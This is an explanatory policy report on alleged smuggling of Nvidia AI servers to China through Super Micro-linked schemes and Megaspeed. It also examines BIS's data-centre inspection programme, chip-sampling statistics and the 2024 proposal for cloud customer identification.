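Super Micro presents itself as a victim. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said the men had deceived the company, according to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw resigned from the board, and the independent directors opened an investigation that also covers the company's wider export compliance. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) reports that in December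 Super Micro blamed "three rogue individuals" for bypassing its checks.

### The sales to a company in Thailand

Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. The two men allegedly directed executives of a South-East Asian company to order servers from Super Micro as if for its own use. This buyer, called Company-1 in the indictment, is not Megaspeed. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026), which cites people familiar with the matter, identifies Company-1 as a Bangkok firm with a key role in Thailand's national AI effort. The same people named the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which is not a defendant, as one of several suspected end customers.

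Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. The servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips, all far above the American licence threshold.

In March, the U.S. Department of Justice gave two figures that news reports often merge. Company-1, the alleged front company, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in total between 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth of them allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. In its report on the December indictment, Reuters describes the whole scheme as an attempt to divert more than $2.5 billion worth of servers.

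Neither announcement gives a number of chips, but another Super Micro order allows a rough estimate. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that a buyer in a separate prosecution ordered 232 servers for $61.8 million, or about $266,000 each. At that price, $510 million would buy about 1,900 servers and $2.5 billion about 9,400. With eight chips per server, that is roughly 15,000 and 75,000 chips. The true numbers are probably lower because servers with the newer B200 cost more.

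BIS had no licence application to examine, because a sale to a genuine Thai company needed no licence in practice until November 2026. Super Micro had to decide for itself whether Company-1 was the real end user, and it relied partly on documents that the defendants and Company-1's executives had allegedly falsified. If Liaw knew that the servers were going on to China, the sale needed a licence from the start, but officials could not learn what he knew from an invoice made out to a company in Bangkok.

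The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* points out that the Justice Department is prosecuting people for shipping chips that the administration has since begun to allow into China, though this is true of only some of the hardware. The B200 is too powerful to qualify for the January 2026 concession, and the H200 still needs a licence, which the department says neither Super Micro nor the defendants ever had.

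### Audits and dummy servers

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to have the holds lifted. Liaw allegedly told staff who had raised concerns to "speed up their compliance review", according to Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026). Liaw was a founder of Super Micro and sat on its board, which put the staff in an awkward position.

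Super Micro was right to ask for evidence that Company-1 had enough data-centre space to run so many machines, but it got that evidence from the people it was supposed to be checking. Prosecutors say Chang helped to produce false leases showing enough space.

Nvidia was also worried about the region. According to Fortune (2025), The Information reported in December 2024 that Nvidia had asked Super Micro and Dell to confirm that customers in South-East Asia still had the servers they had bought. Nvidia needed the server builders' help because they, or the dealers they supplied, had sold the finished machines.

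Super Micro audited Company-1's stock in August 2025. Chang had allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and worked with Company-1 to control what the auditors could see. The conspirators allegedly filled rented premises with thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of the Super Micro machines that had already gone to China. During a separate inspection, a Super Micro auditor was allegedly away enjoying himself at the front company's expense, according to The Next Web's account of the indictment.

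Some of the same dummies were used again in December 2025, when the Commerce Department arranged to check the servers itself. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked the dummies, used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, moved the stickers onto the dummies and their boxes, and repacked the machines in Super Micro's packaging. Surveillance cameras filmed them, and the Justice Department published the pictures.

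An inspector who counts machines and compares their serial numbers with the shipping records can be fooled in this way, because a serial-number sticker can be put on a dummy. Switching on a random sample would have exposed the dummies. Electricity bills would have helped if Company-1 had claimed to be using the servers, since 2,000 eight-chip machines draw about 20 megawatts, but they would have been less useful if it had claimed the servers were in storage.

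Both inspections also came too late to stop the best-documented shipments and could at most have revealed that the servers were missing. The servers worth $510 million had allegedly left by mid-May, three months before Super Micro's audit and about seven months before the government's visit in December.

### Who owned Megaspeed?

Megaspeed began as part of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors, and separated from it in 2023. World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, says Megaspeed soon bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips. Most came through the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States had sanctioned for aiding China's military.

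In November 2023 Megaspeed's owner sold it to a Singaporean shell company belonging to Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean who later became its chief executive. Four days later Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner, according to Thairath Online, which draws on reporting by Bloomberg. Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of that year. Its reported $2 billion of purchases were about 350 times that amount.

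Megaspeed's ownership mattered because, under the headquarters test BIS had announced a month before the sale, the company would need a licence for its chips if its ultimate parent was Chinese. Nvidia told The New York Times for *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* that its compliance team had concluded that a company based outside China wholly owned and operated Megaspeed, with no Chinese shareholders. American investigators remained unsure who really controlled it.

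Company registers are good evidence of who legally owns a company's shares, but they are less useful for finding out who runs or funds the company. According to Farrell, prosecutors allege that a person they call "Owner-1" stepped down as Megaspeed's managing director in November 2023 but kept a leading role. A person familiar with the case told Reuters that Owner-1 was Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman. The indictment does not name her or accuse her of wrongdoing.

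A young cloud company might pay for chips with loans or customers' deposits, so having little cash proves nothing by itself. Prosecutors now allege that Shao financed purchases of servers for Megaspeed and its customers, which would explain where some of the money came from.

### Sealed crates and missing chips

Megaspeed sent chips to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, allegedly run by a subsidiary called Speedmatrix. BIS officials visited the Malaysian site in late 2024 and found Nvidia servers still in sealed crates, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites the New York Times. This was suspicious because AI servers are expensive and lose value quickly, so an owner has good reason to start using them soon. The crates might have been waiting for shipment to China, or for a building to get its power connection. The officials had found the servers where Megaspeed was supposed to have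 them, so they had no offence to point to unless somebody moved them unlawfully.

A count of Megaspeed's chips offered better evidence. Bloomberg found that the company had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked Megaspeed's data centres, according to Ben's Bites' summary, *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. Customs authorities could see what had entered a country and Nvidia's staff could see what was in the rooms they visited, but neither had a complete list of where Megaspeed kept its chips. The gap could therefore include chips in storage or at sites Nvidia had not visited, as well as any that had gone to China.

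Megaspeed's declared data centres also looked too small for its imports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling banned*. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has acquired more than 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, worth $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion. If they were all H100s in standard servers, running them would take about 173 megawatts before cooling, and a company using that much electricity should be able to show where it is used.

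Nvidia said in October 2025 that its staff had visited Megaspeed several times, most recently that week, and had found no evidence of diversion. It called Megaspeed "a small commercial cloud". Two months later, Tom's Hardware described Megaspeed as Nvidia's largest buyer in South-East Asia. Nvidia's staff may well have found an ordinary cloud business, because Megaspeed could lawfully rent chips to Chinese companies. But seeing some of the chips in legitimate use would not have shown them where the others were.

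### Chips still arrived after Nvidia stopped selling

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. Nvidia's general counsel told lawmakers that American authorities had asked for records on Megaspeed late that year, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). In May 2025 the department made a broader request covering Nvidia's direct and indirect sales. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026).

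Also in June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the two departments describe as its chief executive at the time. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Commerce paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). As of mid-November 2026, the United States had announced no charges over Megaspeed, two years after investigators first became suspicious.

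Super Micro says it blocked Megaspeed in February 2025, four months before Nvidia did. Both companies had some grounds for refusing the customer, but they decided separately, and a refusal by one did not stop the other from supplying Megaspeed.

Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after Nvidia cut it off, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). A ban on direct sales does not recover chips that distributors and server builders already hold, and it is hard to enforce against a buyer who uses another name. The imports alone do not show that Nvidia broke its own ban or that the chips went to China.

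The December indictment alleges that Liaw told a broker to have a Japanese front company order more than 1,000 servers, some with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, for shipment to Megaspeed. It also accuses Shao of using his own companies to hide that he was ordering for Megaspeed and customers in China. One of those companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

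In July 2025, a month after Nvidia's ban, Liaw allegedly messaged Shao asking him to order 256 servers quickly. A supplier that searched the order for Megaspeed's name might have found nothing. To connect Shao's companies with Megaspeed, it would have needed to know who was paying and where the servers would end up. Export rules expect sellers to ask about both when they see a red flag, but here a senior manager at the seller was allegedly helping the buyer hide the answers.

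### What the companies and governments say

Megaspeed says it runs a lawful business and cooperated with the American inspections. It has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips and check its export compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census could explain much of the gap Bloomberg found if it matched every chip's serial number with a current location. After the allegations about Company-1, investigators would have reason to check the chips as well as their labels.

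The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned for less than two weeks over an affair with Alice Huang, whom some American officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence, an allegation that Beijing rejects.

Jensen Huang told Congress in early December that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed, but promised to "get to the bottom" of it. Within a week, prosecutors had published their allegation that Megaspeed facilitated diversion. Nvidia says it is cooperating with the government, and has delayed a quarterly financial filing while it examines possible export violations. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no evidence that Huang had broken the law.

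Singapore's police investigated Alice Huang over suspected false declarations about server purchases but found insufficient evidence that she had committed offences. They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in Megaspeed, and the government barred her from returning. According to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), investigations into Megaspeed and six other people continue. Singapore has agreed to keep discussing the case with Washington. The police were considering offences under Singaporean law, so the decision on Alice Huang does not clear the company of breaking American export law.

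The United States was putting pressure on Malaysia well before the indictments. According to another article in Fortune (2025), Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said in March 2025 that Washington wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, and the government planned tighter rules. Malaysian officials are better placed than American ones to follow a server after it arrives, because they control the ports and can enter the buildings where servers are kept. They would still have to track it for years, through any later sale or move.

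Landlords can act as well, as Bridge Data Centres did when it removed Megaspeed from a site in Malaysia. A data-centre operator can see a tenant's racks and electricity use every day, so it has better information than an occasional visitor. But a removed tenant has to move its servers elsewhere, and the landlord has no way to track them.

### Other smuggling cases

Screening worked well for the order of 232 servers that CRN describes. The buyers were supposedly acting for a company in Thailand. In January 2024 a Super Micro employee noticed that nobody from the Thai company was on the emails, and that one of the other companies involved was based in China. Staff at the chip designer, probably Nvidia, were suspicious too. Super Micro put the order on hold and refunded the partial payment. Prosecutors later charged three people.

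Super Micro could stop that order because the buyers had made careless mistakes and, as far as prosecutors allege, had no help from anyone senior at the company. In the Company-1 case, staff had similar suspicions but were allegedly working against one of the company's founders.

Another investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, led to the seizure of more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025). The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* also announced the arrest of two other businessmen, though the allegations against them were unproven at the time. The network allegedly used false papers and relabelled the goods.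 Officials recovered chips in this case before they could leave for China, which is much harder once a shipment has reached a warehouse abroad.

By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations into chip smuggling. The route a server took to China is sometimes unknown. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server builder, said in late 2026 that a machine found in Shanghai with banned Nvidia chips had originally gone to Malaysia (TechSpot, *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*, 2026). Gigabyte's records showed the first delivery, but investigators would have to trace the rest of the route through other companies' records, which may not exist.

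### How many chips reach China illegally?

Criminal cases reveal only the schemes that were discovered, so researchers have tried to estimate the total. One estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It puts the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because Grunewald and Fist had no direct count and had to infer the total from press reports and other public evidence.

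The low end of that range, 10,000 chips, would fill half of a 20,000-chip cluster, while the high end, 140,000, would fill seven such clusters. If most were H100s, the median estimate would be well above the 81,000 H100 equivalents at Huawei's Horinger site. Smuggled chips are probably less useful than the same number bought openly, because buyers may receive them in small batches and can't easily get repairs from Nvidia.

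The Financial Times, cited by The Next Web, estimated that China obtained about $1 billion worth of advanced AI processors in the three months after the last major tightening of American controls. At roughly $34,000 a chip, the average implied by Megaspeed's reported purchases, that would be about 29,000 chips, or fewer if smugglers charged a large premium.

The Company-1 allegations suggest that the lower estimates are too low. If prosecutors are right, a single scheme sent at least $510 million of servers to China in about three weeks of 2025. That is half the Financial Times's figure for three months. Even after adjusting for the higher price of B200 servers, it could be about as many chips as the low end of the CNAS range for all of 2024. Smuggling may have grown between the two years, so the low estimate for 2024 could still be right.

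Megaspeed makes the total harder to estimate. Its reported 136,000 chips are close to the CNAS median for the single year 2024, but it bought them over about three years and certainly had some of them in its data centres. It would therefore be wrong to count all or none of them as smuggled. The seizures are much smaller. Even if the $50 million seized in Operation Gatekeeper had all been chips, it would amount to only about 1,500 at the same average price, or roughly 1 per cent of the CNAS median.

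## Data centres that accept inspection in exchange for chips

American officials need the owner's consent to inspect a data centre abroad, and an owner with something to hide has little reason to give it. To encourage consent, BIS began in October 2024 to let foreign operators that opened their records and buildings to American officials receive advanced AI chips without a separate licence for each shipment.

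### What the programme requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already had a list of validated end users, mostly factories in China that it had approved in advance to receive controlled equipment. It added a version for data centres, the Data Center Validated End User authorisation. This covered any country where the most powerful AI chips needed a licence, apart from China and others under American arms embargoes. Data-centre operators could apply themselves, or a supplier could apply for them. BIS expected only about ten applications.

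An applicant has to describe its ownership, its links with governments and armed forces, and any dealings with organisations on American restricted lists. It must also name its current and potential customers, unless the law forbids this, and explain how much computing power each kind of use needs. The application also covers guards, staff access, cybersecurity and a plan to keep Chinese equipment out of the building. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments review it together. A strong application isn't enough by itself, because they also look for assurances from the host government about the safe use of the chips.

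BIS sets the conditions in an approval letter. For example, it may limit how much computing power the operator can sell to customers from countries of concern. The operator must report twice a year which chips it holds, when they arrived, who received them, who its customers are and how those customers use the machines. It must let American officials review these records on site. It may use the chips only at its own approved facilities and needs further permission to send them elsewhere.

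The inventory reports fill a gap in the ordinary export rules, whose general record-keeping requirements don't include a running inventory. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that exporters' filings show how many chips a customer has received in total but not how many it still has. Without a running inventory, an inspector who finds 900 chips at a site that received 1,000 can't tell whether the other 100 broke, moved to another building or went to China.

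BIS can revise, suspend or revoke an approval, and the 2024 rule does not limit the grounds. Later guidelines name several, including a refusal to cooperate with audits and the end of an agreement between the two governments. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's analysis, BIS removed three facilities in China from the list at the end of 2025. A data-centre operator would have to plan for the possible loss of its approval.

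### No data centre on the list

The AI Diffusion Rule changed the programme three months after it began. Approvals became either universal, for companies from the United States and its closest allies, or national, each valid in a single country. The limit for a company with national approval was the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in that country at the start of 2025, rising to about 320,000 in 2027.

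BIS also added detailed guidelines, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*. Operators must report nearly all investment and lending from China and account for the chips at each facility, including failed chips and any they have resold. Every year, an outside firm accredited to assess cloud providers for the American government must certify the operators' security. Server rooms may not have windows, and each site needs either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time.

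At the same time, BIS shortened the half-yearly report. Operators no longer had to describe how they were using their computing power, and only those with national approval had to list their customers. BIS would therefore have received more information about where the chips were and less about how they were being used.

When the programme began, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it would publish the name and location of each approved data centre in its regulations. On 17 May 2026, more than nineteen months later, the list contained only approvals under the older programme, for four companies in China and one in India. A recent approval might not have appeared yet, because an operator can use its approval letter before BIS updates the list.

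Uncertainty about the rules probably discouraged applicants. The Diffusion Rule remained law after BIS stopped enforcing it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, confirmed this a year later in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

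The original data-centre programme predates the Diffusion Rule, so by the reasoning of BIS's guidance on the headquarters test, operators could have applied under the 2024 terms all along. But they would have had to work this out for themselves, and then spend heavily on guards and security assessments that the next rule might make unnecessary.

### The Gulf licences

G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, obtained individual licences instead. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced in November 2025 that each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300s. If a GB300 is about as fast as a B200 on 8-bit numbers, each company could obtain the equivalent of roughly 80,000 H100s, about the size of Huawei's Horinger site.

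The Commerce Department made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not spell these out when it announced the sales. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported the same day that BIS was "engaging" with the companies about the requirements, which suggests that officials still had to settle some details. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026), a memo for the Middle East Institute, recommends a clear roadmap for chip exports to the Gulf and raises the idea of publicising the requirements. Other operators would then know what they had to offer, and outsiders could judge whether the conditions were as strict as those of the validated end user programme.

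The company that buys the chips may not be the one that runs them. In May 2025, for example, G42 and its partners announced a large campus in Abu Dhabi that G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. At a site like that, G42 could tell an inspector which chips it had bought, but the operators would know more about who was using them. The January 2025 version of the validated end user programme dealt with this by requiring separate approvals for the chips' owner and the operator.

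The 35,000 figure is a ceiling on purchases, so it doesn't show how many chips have arrived. Shipping in stages would give BIS some leverage, because it could hold back the next batch if a company broke its conditions. Miller & Chevalier report that in July 2026 BIS issued a rule that gave the United Arab Emirates more favourable treatment. If such changes let Emirati companies buy more chips without a licence, BIS will have fewer shipments to hold back.

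Avellar and Grunewald report that G42 is also developing a system for Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains, to make the use of computing power more transparent. Such a system could provide evidence of how chips are used, which counting them can't, but someone other than G42 would need to check it.

### Why an operator would cooperate

A data centre costs a lot to build and earns very little until the chips arrive. An operator that needs a licence for every shipment can't be sure when its data centre will open. BIS processed licence applications more slowly in 2025 and early 2026 amid staff turnover and a long government shutdown, according to Miller & Chevalier. Advance approval would avoid most of that waiting. For universal approvals, BIS planned to decide on complete applications within 30 days.

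An operator that expects to buy new chips every few years has a strong reason to keep its approval, unlike someone who wants a single large batch to resell in China, because revoking the approval won't bring those chips back. The programme is therefore most attractive to established companies, which are the least likely to smuggle. It could still help BIS catch smugglers by letting the agency spend less time on licences for reliable customers and more on the rest.

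Until late 2026 the programme also had little to offer operators in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where it might have been most useful. Its original version applied only where chips needed a licence, and in practice most buyers in those countries didn't need one, so they would have gained nothing by letting American inspectors in. Since the November 2026 rule, many operators there do need licences, so advance approval would now benefit them.

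Hidden ownership is a harder problem. BIS asks applicants who owns and finances them, but it relies largely on their answers. Nvidia's compliance team concluded that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, and prosecutors now allege that a Chinese businessman paid for some of Megaspeed's servers. A company willing to hide its backers from a supplier could hide them from BIS too. BIS could revoke the approval if it discovered the lie, but by then the company might have received thousands of chips.

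The offer of chips may also go to a company that can't guarantee an inspection by itself. Many data-centre owners rent space to tenants who bring their own servers. The landlord can let an inspector into the building, but it can't open a tenant's machines or promise that they will stay. The tenant can agree to an inspection but can't guarantee access to the building. In January 2025 BIS began to require signed commitments from the other companies involved in running a site. This makes each company's responsibilities clearer, but more companies have to agree.

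### Ways to check a site

Avellar and Grunewald compare methods that the government could introduce within about a year. They base their effectiveness ratings on their own judgement rather than tests. "High" means that even a buyer backed by a government would find the method difficult to evade, and "medium" means that a sophisticated buyer could evade it.

| Method | Effectiveness | Access required |
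|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive |
| Remote video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, during set-up only |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive |
| Checks of export documents | Low | Not invasive |

Before an on-site inspection, the operator would send BIS or an auditor its inventory, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will be present. The inspectors would then pick chips at random, compare their serial numbers with the inventory, look for tampered labels and check that the equipment works. These precautions are partly a response to the Super Micro case, in which dummy servers were allegedly used to deceive inspectors and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

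A visit would deserve the high rating if inspectors switched on the chips they had picked and obtained cryptographic proof of each one's identity, but not if they only read labels. Avellar and Grunewald suggest the cryptographic check as a stronger but slower option.

Video inspection is cheaper than site visits because nobody has to travel. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses sealed cameras to watch nuclear material, and United Nations inspectors once used remote-controlled cameras at missile test stands in Iraq. In a data centre, the main danger is that the operator could replace the live picture with an AI-generated one. Each camera would therefore carry a digital certificate to prove where the footage came from, and would be placed in view of at least one other camera.

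In a video walkthrough, the operator's staff carry the camera and an auditor tells them where to go. The auditor might make requests they couldn't have prepared for, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. This makes it harder to fake the video, but a real video could still show a convincing replica of a server.

Cameras and visits also cover only the sites being inspected. In Iraq, the nuclear agency's inspectors concentrated on the sites they already knew about and missed a secret weapons programme. Similarly, if BIS inspects only approved data centres, it won't detect chips that have gone elsewhere unless an inventory check finds them missing.

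A random return request instead brings the chip to the inspector. BIS would keep a central register of chips and their owners, pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy or another official office. Staff there would check each chip and return it. A smuggler whose chips were in Shanghai would struggle to get them back to Malaysia and then to the embassy in time. BIS could also require owners to use a major courier, whose records would show where it had collected the parcel.

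Embassies would need secure storage and people who could recognise a replica or a swapped serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. BIS would also need the register first, and would need help from foreign governments and dealers to include resold chips in it.

Private auditors could carry out most of these checks for BIS, but no system for accrediting them exists yet. Accreditation would let BIS exclude careless auditors, but auditors would still have a reason to please the companies that hire them. In the Super Micro case, one of the defendants allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. BIS could reduce this risk by choosing the auditor and billing the operator.

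### How many chips must an inspector check?

An inspector doesn't need to examine every chip to find out whether a large number are missing. Suppose that 5 per cent of the chips in a site's inventory have gone. A chip picked at random then has a 95 per cent chance of being there. If the inspector picks n chips, the chance that all of them are there is 0.95 multiplied by itself n times. To have at least a 95 per cent chance of finding a gap, the inspector needs this figure to be no more than 5 per cent:

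0.95^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The inspector therefore has to check 59 chips. This number depends on the share of chips that is missing and hardly changes with the size of the site. It would be 58 for a site with 2,000 chips and 59 for one with 35,000.

| Share missing | Chips missing from a site of 35,000 | Chips to check for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7,000 | 14 |
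| 10% | 3,500 | 29 |
| 5% | 1,750 | 59 |
| 1% | 350 | about 300 |

Sampling is very good at exposing an operator that has sent most of its chips to China, but less good at catching one that sells a few at a time. If 1 per cent of the chips have gone, a sample of 59 has only a 45 per cent chance of detecting that any are missing. A second visit with a fresh sample would raise this to about 70 per cent.

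The calculation assumes that the inspector picks each chip separately from the whole inventory. Smugglers usually move whole servers, so checking all 64 chips in eight servers would be quicker but would amount to only eight independent checks. With 5 per cent of the servers missing, the chance of finding a gap would be about 34 per cent. The inspector needs to visit 59 different servers, but only has to check one chip in each.

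If an operator has replaced the missing chips with dummies and the inspector recognises only half of the dummies, the sample has to grow from 59 to 119. An operator with several sites might also move chips between them ahead of an inspection, so inspectors should visit the sites at the same time or give very little notice.

An honest operator could fail the test if its records are poor. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which Avellar and Grunewald cite, about 0.45 per cent had to be physically replaced each year. If an operator replaced chips at that rate and didn't update its inventory for a year, a sample of 59 would have a 23 per cent chance of including a chip that was no longer there. A missing chip is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of smuggling. The validated end user programme's inventory reports would prevent many of these false alarms.

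Avellar and Grunewald use the same replacement rate to argue that return requests would add little to a data centre's normal maintenance. That is true of large sites, since one with 35,000 chips would replace about 160 a year anyway and a full sample would add only 59. But a site with 2,000 chips would replace only nine, so a full sample would be more than six times its normal replacements. BIS could request fewer chips from small sites and draw its sample from a whole country, but it would then learn less about any one operator.

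### What BIS can afford

Miller & Chevalier report that BIS's budget rose by $44 million for the 2026 fiscal year, for enforcement and the protection of sensitive technology, and that BIS began hiring agents and overseas officers. BIS has asked for another $215 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald put the total request at $450 million, so the 2026 budget must have been about $235 million. That budget is around 5 per cent of what Megaspeed alone reportedly spent on Nvidia chips, and it also has to fund BIS's work on many other goods, including firearms, drones and laboratory equipment.

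The increase for 2027 would more than double the enforcement team and add specialist engineers. Engineers would be especially useful in data centres, where inspectors have to tell working chips from convincing copies. Checking 59 chips takes little work, and most of the effort goes into getting permission to enter, travelling to the site, obtaining a reliable inventory and investigating any missing chips.

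Avellar and Grunewald think that even $450 million would leave BIS short of resources, so they favour methods that private companies can carry out. They would save on-site inspections for high-risk exports and for sites where a cheaper check, such as a video walkthrough or a timed signal that tests where a chip is, has found something wrong. BIS would still need enough of its own staff to follow up warnings and repeat some of the auditors' work.

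## The 2024 proposal to make cloud providers identify customers and report large training runs

Cloud providers can find out who is using the chips more easily than data-centre inspectors can. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that trained very large AI models. The proposal never took effect, but it set out these duties in detail.

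### Two executive orders

The proposal combined two presidential orders with different aims. President Trump signed the first, Executive Order 13984, on 19 January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers who rented American servers, used them for attacks and moved to new ones before investigators could identify them. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not keep track of their customers. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring providers of "infrastructure as a service" to check their customers' identities. These providers rent out processing, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software.

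President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 also required the Commerce Department to propose that cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large AI models that might help with cyberattacks. The proposal had to make foreign resellers check customers' identities too. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Chinese competition as a particular focus, according to ITPro's *US proposes new ‘know-your-customer’ restrictions on cloud providers*.

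The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined customer identification and the reporting of large training runs in one proposed rule. The rule had to cover customers ranging from a hacker who may need only one cheap server to a developer of a leading AI model who needs thousands of chips. It applied to free trials and services that relay internet traffic, as well as to AI clusters.

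### Who is the customer?

Each provider would have had to write its own customer identification programme. The provider would have collected every customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and IP addresses, and verified the identity of foreign customers. Americans would have had to supply the information too, because the provider needed it to work out who was foreign. The Bureau of Industry and Security left out national identity numbers, which it thought would be too burdensome to check. According to comments the bureau received, providers at the time normally asked for only an email address and a means of payment.

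If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify anyone who owned at least 25 per cent of it or had substantial control over it. If five partners each owned 20 per cent, none would meet the ownership threshold, so the provider would have had to find out who controlled the company. This can be difficult even for a supplier that looks closely at one large buyer, as Nvidia did with Megaspeed.

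Providers would have had to keep their records for two years after a customer closed or last used an account, and report to the department each year how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer. They could have worked only with foreign resellers that ran similar checks, and would have had to drop a reseller within 30 days of receiving evidence that it did not. The department could also have restricted or banned accounts for particular foreign customers, or for a whole country, if it found a pattern of abuse.

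### Reports on training runs

A provider would have had 15 days to report a transaction that could result in a foreign customer training a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. In the report, the provider would have had to identify the customer and its owners, estimate the number of operations in the training run, and give the chip type and the expected start and finish dates. It would also have had to describe how the customer protected its model weights and list any security breaches affecting them in the previous four years.

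The duty applied when the provider knew about the training run. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined knowledge much as it does in export law, so a provider could not avoid reporting by ignoring obvious signs. In one of the proposal's examples, an American company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in cloud credits. The investor has to report the deal if it has reason to believe the developer will use the credits to train such a model.

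The proposed rule contains no numerical threshold. The bureau planned to publish the technical conditions separately and update them as AI changed. The figure of 10^26 operations comes from Order 14110, which used it for developers' own reports. The order also applied it to cloud providers, together with a minimum cluster size, until the department chose its own conditions.

### What became of the proposal

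On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Order 14110, which was the basis for the training reports and the checks by foreign resellers. His own 2021 order, Order 13984, remained in effect. A presidential notice of March 2026, published by GovInfo, lists it among the measures taken under the national emergency over cyberattacks and mentions no revocation. The department therefore still had a basis for requiring American providers to identify their direct foreign customers.

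The Department of Commerce appears neither to have completed the rule it proposed in 2024 nor to have formally withdrawn it. In March 2025 AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still described the rule as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) does not mention the rule in its highlights of the bureau's spring 2025 agenda. It does mention a separate rule on reports about advanced AI models and computing clusters, which the bureau listed as being at the final stage.

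### Four roles for a cloud provider

The proposal used only some of the roles that cloud providers could play in AI regulation. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues argue that providers could act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. Governments already give other private companies such roles. For example, airlines check passengers' identities and stop some from boarding, and banks keep records that help to expose money laundering.

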